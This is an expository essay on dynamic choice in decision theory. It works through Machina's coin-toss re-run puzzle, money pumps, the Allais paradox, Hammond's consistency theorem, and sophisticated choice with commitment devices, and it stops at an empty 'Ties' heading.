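# Re-running settled gambles: dynamic consistency, sunk costs and commitment

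## The puzzle of the second coin toss

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when the results of its choices are uncertain, and the theory of dynamic choice is the part that deals with choices made in sequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) defines a dynamic choice problem as a series of choices that serves a person's concerns badly even though each choice looks well suited to them. Such a problem can arise when someone offers to re-run a settled gamble, replacing its known result with a fresh play. An agent who compares only the options still open may prefer the fresh play, accept it, and then want to replace the new result too.

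The economist Mark Machina gave the problem its standard form in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). A mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She does not mind which child gets the treat, but she strictly prefers tossing a fair coin for it to giving it to either child outright, because the toss gives both an equal chance. She tosses, and Abigail wins. Before she hands over the treat, Benjamin argues that she should toss again, because she prefers a coin toss to giving Abigail the treat.

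Most parents would reply that Benjamin has had his chance, but it is hard to explain why the mother may take that into account. If she considers only what can still happen, she can either give Abigail the treat or give each child an even chance of it. She had the same options before the first toss and preferred the even chance, so she tosses again. The loser of each later toss can repeat Benjamin's argument, so she keeps tossing and never gives out the treat.

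Someone offered free replays of an ordinary bet would accept them after each loss and stop at the first win. The mother has no such stopping point, because she prefers tossing the coin to any result of the toss.

Peter Diamond, also an economist, had described that preference in 1967, without the second toss. The philosophers Bradley and Stefánsson retell his case in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*. A decision maker must give a good to Robbie, give it to Bobbie, or toss a coin between them. The two would benefit equally from it and deserve it equally. Many people think the toss is better than choosing either outright, because it is fairer. But the decision maker finds it equally good for Robbie or Bobbie to have the good, so the toss seems to be exactly as good as choosing outright, since its result is equally good however the coin lands. Diamond meant the case as an objection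 to John Harsanyi's utilitarianism, on which all three options are equally good. His decision maker chooses only once, whereas Machina's mother has to choose again after the coin has landed.

### A price on each re-run

So far the mother has lost only time. To make her loss measurable, suppose that after the first toss she will be offered *N* re-runs on fixed dates, whether or not she declines earlier offers. She pays an amount *e* for each re-run, small enough that she still prefers a fresh toss minus *e* to any certain result. Money she has already paid does not alter her preferences. After the last date, the current result stands.

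How well the mother does depends on how she chooses. A naive agent takes what looks best now, without predicting its later choices. A naive mother accepts the first offer because she prefers a toss minus *e* to the certain result in front of her. Once the coin lands, she again faces a certain result, so she accepts the second offer for the same reason. By the last date she has given up *N* × *e*, and one child has the treat, just as one child had it after the first toss. It may be a different child, but she has no preference between them.

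Suppose the mother would pay up to $2 to exchange a certain result for a fresh toss, each re-run costs 50 cents, and she is offered twelve. Each time she accepts, she seems to gain $1.50, but she loses that gain when the coin lands and the result is certain again. After twelve re-runs she is $6 poorer, which is three times what a fair toss was worth to her. She would have done better to give the treat to one child at the start, without a toss.

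A series of offers like this is a money pump, meaning that the agent finds each offer acceptable but is certain to end up worse off after accepting them all. The standard victim of a money pump has circular preferences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Alex prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A. He pays a dollar for each exchange, so after three exchanges he has his original computer and three dollars less. The mother ranks the toss first and the two certain results equal below it, so her preferences are not circular. She returns to her starting point because each toss she buys leaves her with one of the certain results, which she ranks below another toss.

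### The mother's decision tree

A decision tree sets out choices and chance events in order, each as a node. The mother's tree begins with a choice node, where she can give the treat to Abigail, give it to Benjamin, or toss a coin. The toss leads to a chance node with two branches, each ending in another choice node, where she can keep the result or pay for a re-run.

A plan specifies what to choose at every choice node the agent might reach. If the mother tosses the coin and is offered just one re-run, she has four plans. The table gives the chances and costs of each plan *ex ante*, before the coin first lands. Her *ex post* position is the one she is in after it has landed.

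| Plan after the first toss | Abigail's chance | Benjamin's chance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep either result | 1/2 | 1/2 | nothing |
| Re-run only if Abigail wins | 1/4 | 3/4 | *e*, with probability 1/2 |
| Re-run only if Benjamin wins | 3/4 | 1/4 | *e*, with probability 1/2 |
| Re-run either result | 1/2 | 1/2 | *e*, for certain |

Before the first toss, the mother has an easy choice. Keeping the result, whichever it is, gives the children even chances and costs nothing. Re-running the toss, whatever the result, gives them the same even chances and costs *e*. The two plans that re-run only one of the results also cost something, and they are less fair. She is relying here on reduction, the rule that a plan is worth as much as the one-shot gamble with the same final prizes and probabilities. By this rule, two tosses are worth no more to her than one if only the last counts.

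*Ex post*, however, Abigail has won, and the mother compares a certain result with a fresh toss minus *e*. She follows separability, the rule that a choice depends only on what can still happen. (Economists often call this rule consequentialism, a word with another meaning in ethics.) She therefore leaves Benjamin's lost chance out of the comparison. That lost chance is a borne risk, a possibility that the agent was exposed to but that did not come about. Without it, her choice looks just like the one she faced at the start, so she pays for the re-run.

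Dynamic consistency means following, at each later node, the plan preferred at the start. The mother preferred to keep the result whichever child won, but now she re-runs the toss. In the general form of the problem that Bradley and Stefánsson describe, someone prefers one option to another both if an event occurs and if it does not, but prefers the second option overall. The mother prefers to re-run the toss if Abigail wins and also if Benjamin wins, but overall she prefers to keep the result.

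Her preference also breaks the independence axiom, the central assumption of expected utility theory. According to the axiom, anyone who prefers A to B should prefer a chance of A to the same chance of B, whatever the rest of the gamble is. Leave *e* aside for a moment. The mother prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat outright. By independence she should then prefer

- a half chance of a fresh toss, with the treat going to Benjamin otherwise, to
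- a half chance of Abigail getting the treat, with the treat going to Benjamin otherwise.

But the lower gamble is simply the fair toss, and the upper one leaves Abigail with a chance of a quarter. A mother who wants even chances ranks them the other way round. The formula for expected utility leads to the same clash. If *u* measures how good each result is, then

expected utility of the toss = ½ *u*(Abigail gets it) + ½ *u*(Benjamin gets it),

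and an average can never exceed the larger of the two numbers in it. No choice of *u* can place the toss above both results. Nor does the clash depend on the details of Machina's family: *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* starts from the Diamond and Machina examples and finds that even very weak notions of fairness *ex ante* are inconsistent with the axiom.

### Why this is not an ordinary change of mind

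Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, defines dynamic consistency as a match between planned and actual choice in the absence of new information. If the mother learned after the toss that the treat contained nuts and that Abigail was allergic to them, she would be right to reconsider, and doing so would not make her dynamically inconsistent. She does learn how the coin fell, but her plan already covered that. She knew beforehand that one child would win and the other would complain, and she planned to keep the result anyway.

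Her tastes have not changed either. The older literature on inconsistent planning began with people whose tastes do change. Lotito retells a case from the economist Peter Hammond, in which someone considers trying an addictive drug. His first choice is to take it for a while and stop, his second is never to start, and his last is addiction. Once he starts, he becomes an addict and prefers continuing to stopping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a milder case, in which someone always plans to save for retirement but always prefers to spend when the day comes, because a reward looks larger as it gets closer. In both cases, the person later reverses their ranking of the same two options. The mother keeps paying because she prefers a toss to a certain result both before and after the coin lands.

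The toss does change the children's chances, though. Discussing a similar case, Bradley and Stefánsson point out that each child has a half chance before the toss, while afterwards one child's chance is 1 and the other's is 0. Someone who cares about chances therefore has a reason to see her options differently once the coin has landed. Bradley and Stefánsson don't think this shows that dynamic consistency is too much to require of her, since she could see the change coming and should have allowed for it when she planned. That is a fair reply to the naive mother, who knows in advance when she will repeat her mistake, but it leaves open how she should have allowed for the change.

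### Four claims that cannot all stand

The theory offers two ways of taking one's later self into account. An agent using sophisticated choice predicts its later choices and picks the best plan that it will actually carry out. An agent using resolute choice carries out the plan that was best at the start, even if a fresh comparison would favour leaving it. A sophisticated mother who foresees that she will give in to an offer does not choose a plan that depends on refusing it, whereas a resolute mother plans to refuse and does so.

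To see what each of these costs, it helps to write down everything that the puzzle assumes about the mother.

- *The preference for the toss.* A fresh fair toss, even minus *e*, is better than a certain result.
- *Separability.* Her choice at each node depends only on what can still happen.
- *Reduction.* She values each plan by its final prizes and probabilities alone.
- *Sticking to the plan.* At each node she does what the plan she preferred at the start prescribes.

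Her best plan is to toss once and keep the result, because of reduction and because she would rather not pay for nothing. But her preference for the toss and separability imply that she will pay for a re-run whichever child wins, so she cannot stick to the plan. At least one of the four assumptions must be rejected, and the main answers to the puzzle differ over which.

The naive mother stops sticking to the plan and loses *N* × *e*. The sophisticated mother gives up reduction. She would take the free fair toss from a list of one-shot gambles, but she will not choose the plan that amounts to the same gamble, because she does not believe she would carry it out. She still loses something, but less than the naive mother. According to Bradley and Stefánsson, most decision theorists think rationality requires this kind of sophistication.

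The resolute mother gives up separability, and so does Machina's own answer. In a passage that Lotito quotes, he treats risk already borne as "gone in the sense of" consumed, rather than irrelevant. On this view, Benjamin's chance was a real part of what the mother gave him, and he has used it up. Updateless choice also gives up separability, but it doesn't require a plan made in advance. The agent follows the policy she would have judged best before observing anything, so a mother who had never thought about re-runs until Benjamin raised the matter would still refuse.

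Describing the results more fully also lets us keep all four claims, at least in form. "Abigail gets the treat after winning a fair toss" may not be the same result as "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her". If the two differ in value, the mother can prefer a toss to picking Abigail and still have no reason to toss again once Abigail has won. Her preference for a toss over a sure result then applies only when no fair toss produced that result. Whether this explains her refusal to toss again or merely renames it is disputed.

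Expected utility theory rejects the preference for the toss. If the mother does not mind which child gets the treat, the theory implies that she has no reason to pay even a cent to let a coin decide, so Benjamin's argument loses its premise. This is the most drastic of the answers, since that preference made the example appealing. It also has the most formal support, including a theorem by Hammond that derives the independence axiom from separability across decision trees.

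## The expected-utility answer: only the future counts

According to expected utility theory, when Benjamin complained, the mother was right to consider only what could still happen. She made her mistake before the toss, by preferring it to either of its results.

The averaging argument against that preference extends to gambles with any number of unequal prizes. Suppose a gamble pays one of the prizes *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ. Its expected utility is

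*p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + … + *p*ₙ*u*(*x*ₙ).

If you replace each utility in this sum with the highest of them, the sum rises or stays the same. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the new sum is simply the utility of the best prize. So a gamble is never worth more than its best prize, and it is worth less if there is any chance of something worse. An agent that has won the best prize has nothing to gain from a re-run, even a free one. (Gambles of infinite expected utility are an exception, since every prize they can pay is worth less than the gamble.)

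An agent that maximises expected utility therefore cannot have the preference that makes the mother keep tossing. It doesn't need to remember earlier plays or resolve to keep what it has won in order to be safe.

### Paying for another try

An agent who looks only at the future may still do well to pay for a re-run after a poor result, and then to pay again.

Take a gamble that pays $100 or nothing with equal chances. The agent is risk-neutral, meaning that it values a gamble at its average payout, and it has just lost. It can buy a re-run for $40, and after every result it can buy another at the same price. Let *V* be the value of paying now and choosing well afterwards. The agent hands over $40. Half the time it wins $100 and stops. The other half it loses and faces the same offer as before, which is still worth *V*. So

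*V* = −40 + 50 + *V*/2,

which gives *V* = $20. Refusing is worth nothing, so the agent should pay. It should also stop when it wins, as the equation assumed, because $100 in hand is better than an opportunity worth $20. The figure is easy to check another way: a win takes two re-runs on average, which cost $80, and the prize is $100.

The average hides a wide spread of results:

| Re-run that wins | Probability | Total paid | Net result |
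|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | $40 | $60 gain |
| Second | 1/4 | $80 | $20 gain |
| Third | 1/8 | $120 | $20 loss |
| Fourth | 1/16 | $160 | $60 loss |
| Fifth or later | 1/16 | $200 or more | $100 loss or worse |

With probability 1/8, the first three re-runs all fail and the agent has spent $120, more than the prize. It can no longer come out ahead, since even a win on the next play would leave it $60 down. It should still pay for a fourth re-run, because it will be down $120 for certain if it stops and $100 on average if it carries on. The $120 is a sunk cost, meaning that no available choice can recover it, so it appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. For the same reason, the agent was right to pay for each of the three earlier re-runs, even though they all failed.

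The result also holds when the number of offers is limited. If only one re-run remained, paying for it would be worth −40 + 50 = $10. With two remaining the value is $15, with three it is $17.50, and it approaches $20 as the number grows. For unlimited re-runs at a price *c*, the same equation gives *V* = 100 − 2*c*, so the agent pays for re-runs that cost less than $50 and refuses more expensive ones, however many it has already lost.

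This agent ends with a net loss one time in four, but nobody has pumped money out of it. The seller collects $40 for each re-run and pays out $50 on average. The mother, by contrast, loses money however the coins fall.

Past losses can still matter to an expected-utility agent if they change what it now stands to gain or lose. A risk-averse agent that is $120 poorer may refuse a fourth re-run because it can no longer afford another failure. This is consistent with separability, since the agent's final wealth is part of what can still happen. But two agents with the same tastes, wealth and offers should choose alike, even if one has just lost three times and the other has never gambled.

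### The Allais choices as a tree

So an expected-utility agent handles re-runs sensibly. It doesn't follow that everyone should be one, and many people's preferences conflict with the theory even where fairness plays no part. The best-known example comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who published it in 1953. He asked about two choices:

- $1 million for certain, or a 10% chance of $5 million with an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing;
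- an 11% chance of $1 million, or a 10% chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise.

People commonly take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. No utility function fits both. Preferring the certain million means that

*u*($1m) > 0.10 *u*($5m) + 0.89 *u*($1m) + 0.01 *u*(0),

and taking 0.89 *u*($1m) from each side leaves

0.11 *u*($1m) > 0.10 *u*($5m) + 0.01 *u*(0).

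If you subtract 0.89 *u*(0) from each side, the second preference gives the same inequality with the sign reversed. The contradiction holds for every *u*, no matter how quickly the value of extra money falls off.

A decision tree turns this clash between two separate choices into a clash between a plan and an action. With probability 0.89 the agent gets nothing and the tree ends. With probability 0.11 it reaches a choice node, where it can take $1 million for sure or a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Before chance decides, its plans have these values:

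| Plan for the choice node | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Take the sure million | 0.11 | $1 million |
| Take the gamble | 0.11 × 10/11 = 0.10 | $5 million |

This is Allais's second choice, so an agent with the usual preferences plans to take the gamble. If it reaches the node, it must choose between a certain million and a gamble that might leave it with nothing. If it prefers certainty here, it takes the million and abandons its plan, even though the plan already allowed for everything it has learned.

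Someone might reply that he would take the gamble at the node. Lotito shows that he would then break his plan in a second tree, where the 0.89 branch pays $1 million instead of nothing. In this tree, planning to take the sure million at the node secures $1 million whatever happens, while planning to take the gamble gives the riskier option in Allais's first choice. He prefers the certain $1 million, so he plans to take it. But at the node he faces the same two options as before, and by his own account he takes the gamble. He therefore breaks his plan in one of the two trees, whichever option he prefers at the node.

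The decision theorist Howard Raiffa presented the argument in 1968 with an example that Lotito retells. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If you draw an orange ball, you win a prize *Q*. If you draw a white one, you choose between the sure million and the gamble. You announce at 8.55 what you would choose, draw a white ball at 9.00, and make the choice at 9.05. Raiffa asked whether your choice after drawing a white ball should depend on what *Q* was, and whether your announcement at 8.55 should differ from the choice you would make at 9.05.

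Anyone who answers no to both questions has given up the usual Allais preferences. If the choice at 9.05 does not depend on *Q*, and the announcement matches that choice, then the announcement cannot depend on *Q* either. But the announcement settles Allais's first choice when *Q* is $1 million and the second when *Q* is nothing, and the two choices differ in no other way. The urn is more persuasive than the algebra because the answer to each question is obvious even to someone who has never heard of the independence axiom. It also shows that a defender of the Allais preferences must either let a prize he can no longer win affect his choice, or announce one choice and make another.

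Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Allais Paradox* (2008) shows how the second course can lose money. In his example, he rolls a hundred-sided die at noon, and any number above 34 ends the game with no prize. Otherwise, at 12.05, a switch determines whether the player gets a sure $24,000 or a 33/34 chance of $27,000. The switch starts at the sure prize. Before noon the player pays a penny to move it to the riskier one, and if the game continues after the roll, he pays another penny to move it back. He is then two cents poorer, with the switch where it started. If the game ends at noon, he has lost one cent. A reader commented that he would leave the switch alone, since he knew what he would do later, and keep both pennies. The reader is right, so the example counts only against a player who does not look ahead.

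A preference can be mistaken without leading to a certain loss, however. Leonard Savage, a statistician who helped to found modern expected utility theory, at first shared the Allais preferences but later decided they were a mistake. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, quotes his explanation. A man is buying a car for $2,134.56. Adding a radio would bring the price to $2,228.41, and the difference seems trifling beside the total. Then he reflects that if he already owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio for it. He has found a mistake in his own preferences by considering the same purchase in a different way.

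A defender of expected utility can ask the mother to try the same exercise. Abigail has the treat, and the mother would be just as happy for Benjamin to have it, so the defender asks what she would gain by paying 50 cents for another toss. If she answers that she would gain fairness, then she cares about more than who ends up with the treat, and *u* omits something she values. If she has no answer, she is in the same position as the man with the radio.

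### Hammond's theorem

Raiffa's questions concern a single urn. Hammond extended the argument to every finite decision tree. In Mongin's *Interview of Peter J. Hammond* (2019), he recalls realising in 1980 that adding chance nodes to his earlier work on trees without risk would yield the independence axiom. Hammond's *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988) gives the full argument.

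Hammond derives expected utility from assumptions about behaviour, whereas most derivations impose axioms on an agent's preferences over gambles. He considers a rule that marks one or more moves as acceptable at each choice node of each decision tree, and he makes four assumptions about it.

- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule covers every finite tree that one can build from a given set of results, with a positive probability on each chance branch.
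- *Consistency.* The rule allows the same moves at a node whether the node lies inside a larger tree or begins a tree of its own.
- *Consequentialism.* If two trees make the same final gambles available, the rule leads to the same ones in both, whatever the shape of the trees.
- *Continuity.* The acceptable choices do not jump when the probabilities alter slightly.

Hammond proves from the first three assumptions that the behaviour fits a complete and transitive ranking of gambles that satisfies the independence axiom. With continuity, the behaviour also maximises the expected value of a utility function. The assumption he calls consistency is separability, since it requires the agent to treat what remains of the tree as if nothing had come before. The assumption he calls consequentialism combines reduction with sticking to the plan, because it requires the agent's actual moves to lead to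 the gamble the agent would have picked from a list.

The core of the proof concerns an agent that prefers gamble *A* to gamble *B* when those are its only options. The agent faces a decision tree in which it gets gamble *Q* with probability 1 − *p* and otherwise reaches a choice between *A* and *B*. Here *A*, *B* and *Q* can be any gambles, and *p* any probability above zero.

1. At the choice node only *A* or *B* can still happen. By separability the agent chooses as it would if the node were the start of a tree, so it takes *A*.
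2. By dynamic consistency its action matches the plan it preferred at the start. It therefore preferred the plan of taking *A* to the plan of taking *B*.
3. By reduction each plan is worth the same as the matching one-shot gamble. The agent therefore prefers a chance *p* of *A*, with *Q* otherwise, to a chance *p* of *B*, with *Q* otherwise.

That is the independence axiom. Applied to the mother, these steps lead to a plan to re-run the toss only if Abigail wins, which she rejects as unfair.

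Hammond has to exclude branches with zero probability. If *p* could be zero, both plans would deliver *Q*, and the agent would be indifferent between them. By the same steps in reverse, the agent would then have to be indifferent between *A* and *B*, whatever they were.

The theorem is also more about what an agent does than about how it should deliberate. Anthony DiGiovanni raised this point under Grilo's forum summary (2026) of the 1988 paper, and Grilo agreed. Hammond's rule must always mark at least one option as acceptable. If it marks two, the theorem counts them as equally good, but an agent that could not compare them and picked one arbitrarily would behave the same way.

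Hammond works with decision trees because people rarely settle everything in a single choice. Standard axioms treat an agent as picking one complete plan at the outset, but real decisions let people change their minds along the way. In *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (1992), he objects that agents who follow the main rival theories may revise their plans even though nothing unforeseen has happened. The mother and the player with the switch are both examples.

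### The charge of circularity

Machina objected that arguments of this kind assume what they set out to prove. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice* (Gul and Lantto, 1990) quotes him calling Hammond's assumption "essentially a dynamic version" of the separability that Hammond's opponents already reject. The independence axiom requires an agent to ignore *Q* when ranking two gambles that share it, and separability requires the same when the agent chooses at a node after *Q* has become impossible. Someone who thinks that *Q* matters in the first case may well think it matters in the second.

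Independence and separability are very close. If an agent accepts reduction and sticks to its plans, independence also implies separability, because the agent's best plan is to choose *A* at the node exactly when it would choose *A* over *B* in a fresh choice. So a critic who accepts the other assumptions but rejects independence has already rejected separability, and the proof gives him no new reason to accept independence.

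Still, separability has the same effect as the independence axiom only when combined with the other assumptions. Sarin and Wakker (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility*, study agents who do not know the probabilities and who judge each option by the worst of several candidate probability distributions. Such an agent can satisfy separability and dynamic consistency in a given tree without maximising expected utility, if the order in which it learns things may affect its valuation. It then gives up the rule that only the final list of prizes and chances counts. Sarin and Wakker also report that their theorems use the two conditions only to establish that certain events are separable, so Machina was right about where the argument gets its strength.

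Hill (2019), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, finds a different hidden assumption, again for agents who do not know the probabilities. The usual argument assumes that the agent foresees exactly the news that the theorist drew in the tree. But an investor awaiting the results of a drug trial may expect a partial report or none, in which case her choice today is not a plan for the one report the theorist has in mind. The mother cannot escape the argument this way, because she knows that the coin will land one way or the other and that she will see it land.

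In one of his defences of separability, given in Mongin's interview, Hammond calls his consistency assumption "almost tautological" because an agent's earlier plans have no force once it reaches a node, and what it does there is whatever it would do in the remaining tree alone. But an agent can violate the assumption without contradiction, though doing so may be unreasonable. A mother might refuse a second toss after a fair first one, yet toss a coin if she walked in and found Abigail holding a treat that nobody had awarded. She would choose differently in the two cases even though the same options remained.

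He gives a better reply in the same interview, asking why anyone should treat the rest of a tree as special only when the tree contains risk. His own argument for transitive preferences needs separability too. Suppose someone prefers *A* to *B*, *B* to *C*, and *C* to *A*. Offered all three, they must end up with one, say *A*. If they are instead offered the three in two steps, they can take *B* at once or go on to choose between *A* and *C*. The possible results are the same, so they should end up with *A* again. But if they choose at the second step as they would if offered only *A* and *C*, they take *C*. One can build a similar tree for whichever option they pick from the three.

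He could escape by insisting that a choice between *A* and *C* is different once he has turned down *B*. Machina and the philosopher Edward McClennen, another critic of separability, would not want to accept this, since both assume that a rational agent has a transitive ranking. They could still defend transitivity in other ways, such as with the money pump against Alex and his computers. Or they could argue that a risk someone has borne matters in a way that a refused option does not, but then they would have to explain the difference, as Hammond rightly asks.

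Hammond's other worry is practical. If the past counts, nobody can solve a decision tree without asking what came before it. The mother would have to establish whether Benjamin had his chance in this toss or in one last week, and what she resolved each time. Hammond grants that a fuller theory might cover this by including in its outcomes whether past resolutions were kept or broken, but he thinks his opponents would then have to supply that theory.

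Expected utility theory can also address the puzzle of re-runs using much weaker conditions than separability. Gul and Lantto accept Machina's objection for the sake of argument and look for conditions that he might accept. One of them applies when an agent reaches a node that offers no new options and still includes the option it judged best at the start. They propose that choosing that option again must then be acceptable. The agent cannot be disappointed or elated, because it has lost nothing it wanted and gained no new option.

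This is very nearly Benjamin's argument. The mother thought the toss best at the start, and with a free re-run she can still choose it. Under Gul and Lantto's condition, it must therefore be acceptable to toss again if Abigail wins and to keep the result if Benjamin wins. But she ranks the plan that combines these choices below a single fair toss.

Another of their conditions applies to plans that are equally good. If driving in rain and cycling in sun is as good as taking the bus in rain and walking in sun, then driving in rain and walking in sun must be just as good. The mother violates this condition too. When re-runs are free, she considers keeping whatever the result is and re-running whatever the result is equally good, but she objects to keeping one result and re-running the other.

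Gul and Lantto prove that, for agents whose choices across trees fit a single well-behaved ranking of money gambles, each of these conditions is equivalent to a property called betweenness. If an agent with this property is indifferent between two gambles, she is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. Betweenness is weaker than independence and allows the Allais choices, but it rules out the preferences of the mother, who is indifferent between her two results and prefers a mixture. A critic who rejects Hammond's theorem as circular therefore still faces an argument against the preference that keeps her tossing.

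But Gul and Lantto do not press that argument against her. In a footnote, they attribute her example to fairness in allocating something that cannot be divided, and suggest that it matters less for a theory of rational choice under uncertainty. This exempts the case that raised the puzzle from their argument. If the mother tosses a coin for the children's sake, the dispute is about how fully she should describe the results. She can use expected utility theory to weigh the results once she has listed them, but she has to decide for herself what to list.

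## Sophisticated choice: planning around your later choices

The mother can keep her preference for the toss and still avoid most of the naive agent's loss if she correctly predicts what she will do later. If she knows that she will pay for a re-run, she can treat that later choice as fixed, like the price of the re-run or the fairness of the coin, and make the best choice she can now.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, worked out this approach for a consumer who plans how to spread his spending over time. If nothing unexpected happens, the consumer will stick to his plan when he reconsiders it later if and only if he discounts the future at a constant rate. For example, someone who decides in 1956 how to divide his spending between 1957 and 1958 must give the two years the same relative weight in 1956 as he will in 1957. Strotz supposed that most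 people are born giving extra weight to whatever is close in time. When 1957 arrives, such a person wants to spend more than he planned.

Once the consumer notices this about himself, he can use precommitment, making it impossible or unattractive to depart from his plan. Or he can use consistent planning, rejecting every plan that he will not follow and picking the best of the rest. Later writers call this second approach sophisticated choice. Strotz did not think the consumer could simply follow his original plan, since it is not rational to obey a plan just because it was once the best.

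### Reasoning back from the last choice

*Changing tastes and coherent dynamic choice* (Hammond, 1976) extended the idea from consumption to any series of choices in which a preference later reverses. In its drug example, a potential addict can foresee that he will not stop once he starts. The only plans he would actually carry out are becoming an addict and never starting, and he prefers never to start.

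This is a short case of backward induction, a method of working through a decision tree from the end to the beginning:

1. Find the choice nodes that no further choice follows, and work out which option the agent will prefer at each.
2. Delete the options that the agent will reject there.
3. Move to the choice nodes just before. Each option now leads to a known result or gamble, so find the one the agent will prefer at that node and delete the others.
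4. Repeat until you reach the first node. The remaining options make up the plan.

Hammond's example involves no chance events. *Behaviorally consistent optimal stopping rules* (Karni and Safra, 1990) applies sophisticated choice to agents who face risk, violate the independence axiom and have to decide when to stop, as the mother does.

### Twelve offers and one payment

Suppose again that the mother values a fair toss at $2 more than a certain result, and that she will get twelve offers to re-run the toss for 50 cents each time. Before each offer, one child is the current winner.

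| Offer | If she re-runs now | If she declines now | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelfth | Fair toss, 50 cents still to pay | Certain result, nothing to pay | Re-run |
| Eleventh | Fair toss, $1 still to pay | Fair toss, 50 cents still to pay | Decline |
| Tenth | Fair toss, $1 still to pay | Fair toss, 50 cents still to pay | Decline |

She will accept the twelfth offer, because it is the last and she prefers a fresh toss to a settled result. At the eleventh offer, she knows she will replace the result at the twelfth, whichever child is winning. Another toss now would only add to her bill, so she declines. The same reasoning applies to every earlier offer.

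With *N* offers at a price of *e* each, the sophisticated mother therefore pays *e* once, the naive mother pays *N* × *e*, and a mother who keeps the first result pays nothing. With twelve offers at 50 cents each, they pay 50 cents, $6 and nothing, respectively.

Oddly, the first toss in the sophisticated mother's plan decides nothing. She makes it only because giving the treat away outright would settle who gets it, and she prefers a fair toss for 50 cents to doing that. The children then have to wait until the twelfth date to find out who gets the treat.

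Her loss is not always small. Suppose the first eleven re-runs cost a cent each and the twelfth costs $1.90. She would gladly pay a cent for one re-run and stop there, but she knows that she will buy the twelfth whatever happened before. So she declines all the cheap offers and pays $1.90. A seller who knows her preferences can charge almost the full $2 a toss is worth to her by raising the price of the last re-run.

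### When no offer is known to be the last

All of this depends on the twelfth offer, because it is the only one at which the mother can predict her choice without first predicting another. If the offers go on for ever, backward induction has nowhere to start. A plan to decline every offer from some date onwards would fail, because on that date one more re-run would give her a fresh toss for 50 cents with no further payments, and she would accept it. So she will not carry out any plan that settles who gets the treat. She would decline a re-run if she expected it to lead to endless others, but her later choices would then depend on whether she had accepted one before, which separability does not allow.

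Karni and Safra (1994) studied a related case, in which someone pays to search and may go on without limit. They derived the searcher's plans by taking the limit of the plans for longer and longer finite searches. The searcher stops on finding something good enough, although more than one standard of "good enough" may be consistent. Their result assumes that the searcher never prefers a mixture of two gambles to both of them, but the mother prefers the toss to either of its results. The same method fails for her because the offer she accepts comes later as the number of offers grows, and in the limit she declines them all. She would like to follow that plan, but she would abandon it at the first offer.

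The offers may also be certain to stop, but at a point nobody can predict. If each offer, when it comes, is very likely to be the last, the mother should accept it for much the same reason that she accepts the twelfth. She then pays for every re-run she is offered, just as the naive mother does.

### Paying for fewer options

A sophisticated agent who dislikes the plan it expects to follow has a reason to use a commitment device, an outside arrangement that removes a later option or attaches a penalty to it. For example, the mother can let the winning child eat the treat at once. Whether she faces one possible re-run or twelve, at 50 cents each, she should be willing to pay up to 50 cents for this arrangement, because it gives her the same fair toss without the later payment. She can also promise a neighbour $2 if she ever tosses again. A re-run would then cost her $2.50, more than it is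 worth to her, so she would keep the first result and owe the neighbour nothing.

The mother has to make the arrangement before the first toss. Once Abigail has won, the mother wants a re-run and would no longer pay to prevent one.

Strotz thought it perfectly rational to pay to restrict one's later choices. He took his own salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used. He wondered why people did not do this more, and attributed it to uncertainty about their future tastes and opportunities. That uncertainty also makes people willing to pay to keep their options open. For example, if Abigail eats the treat at once, her mother cannot take it back on learning that it contains nuts.

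A willingness to pay for fewer options also makes it possible to detect sophistication from outside. Nobody can observe the mother's prediction of her own choices, and her ranking of one-shot gambles does not reveal it. Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, looks instead at how an agent ranks whole decision trees. Before the first toss, suppose that the mother compares three trees, each with one re-run at 50 cents:

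- If she must keep the result, the tree is worth $2 more to her than a certain result.
- If she must re-run it, the tree is worth $1.50 more.
- If she is free to choose, a naive mother values the tree at $2 more, because she expects to keep the result. A sophisticated mother values it at $1.50 more.

If she values having a free choice the same as being forced to re-run the toss, but less than being forced to keep the result, this shows that she expects to re-run it and wishes she would not. Siniscalchi turns this pattern into an axiom: removing options that an agent will strictly reject at a later node does not change how much the agent values the tree now. Another axiom requires that adding inferior options to the agent's current choice does not change that value either. Together with a rule for ties, these axioms hold exactly when the agent values every tree the same as the plan that consistent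 planning selects from it. The proof assumes that the agent can rank everything at each node, but it does not assume the independence axiom or dynamic consistency.

### Paying not to know

The mother can also protect herself by not finding out who won. If a neighbour tosses the coin and keeps the result secret until the last offer has lapsed, then as far as the mother can tell, each child still has an even chance. A re-run would cost her 50 cents and give them the same chances, so she declines it. This works as well for her as letting the winner eat the treat at once.

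As Siniscalchi explains, an agent like her faces a trade-off between information and commitment; she doesn't object to information itself. His example concerns an agent who judges each option by the worst of several candidate distributions. To put numbers on it, suppose she wins $100 if she correctly guesses whether a hidden card is red or black. Before guessing, she can see a signal that she knows is right 80% of the time. But she doesn't know what share of the correct signals are red, which could be anything from none to all.

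If she guesses without the signal, she has at worst a 10% chance of winning. If she could commit herself to following the signal, she would have an 80% chance under every distribution. But suppose she sees a red signal and is free to choose. In the worst case for guessing red, every correct signal is black, so this one must be wrong and she has no chance of winning. If she guesses black, her chance is at least one in nine. She therefore guesses against the signal, whichever colour it shows. Assessed before the signal appears, this gives her only a 20% chance of winning. The signal is worth $70 to her with commitment and $10 without it. Siniscalchi notes that in other examples, being unable to commit is so harmful that a sophisticated agent would pay to avoid the information. It is disputed whether this counts against the agent's preferences.

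### Ties

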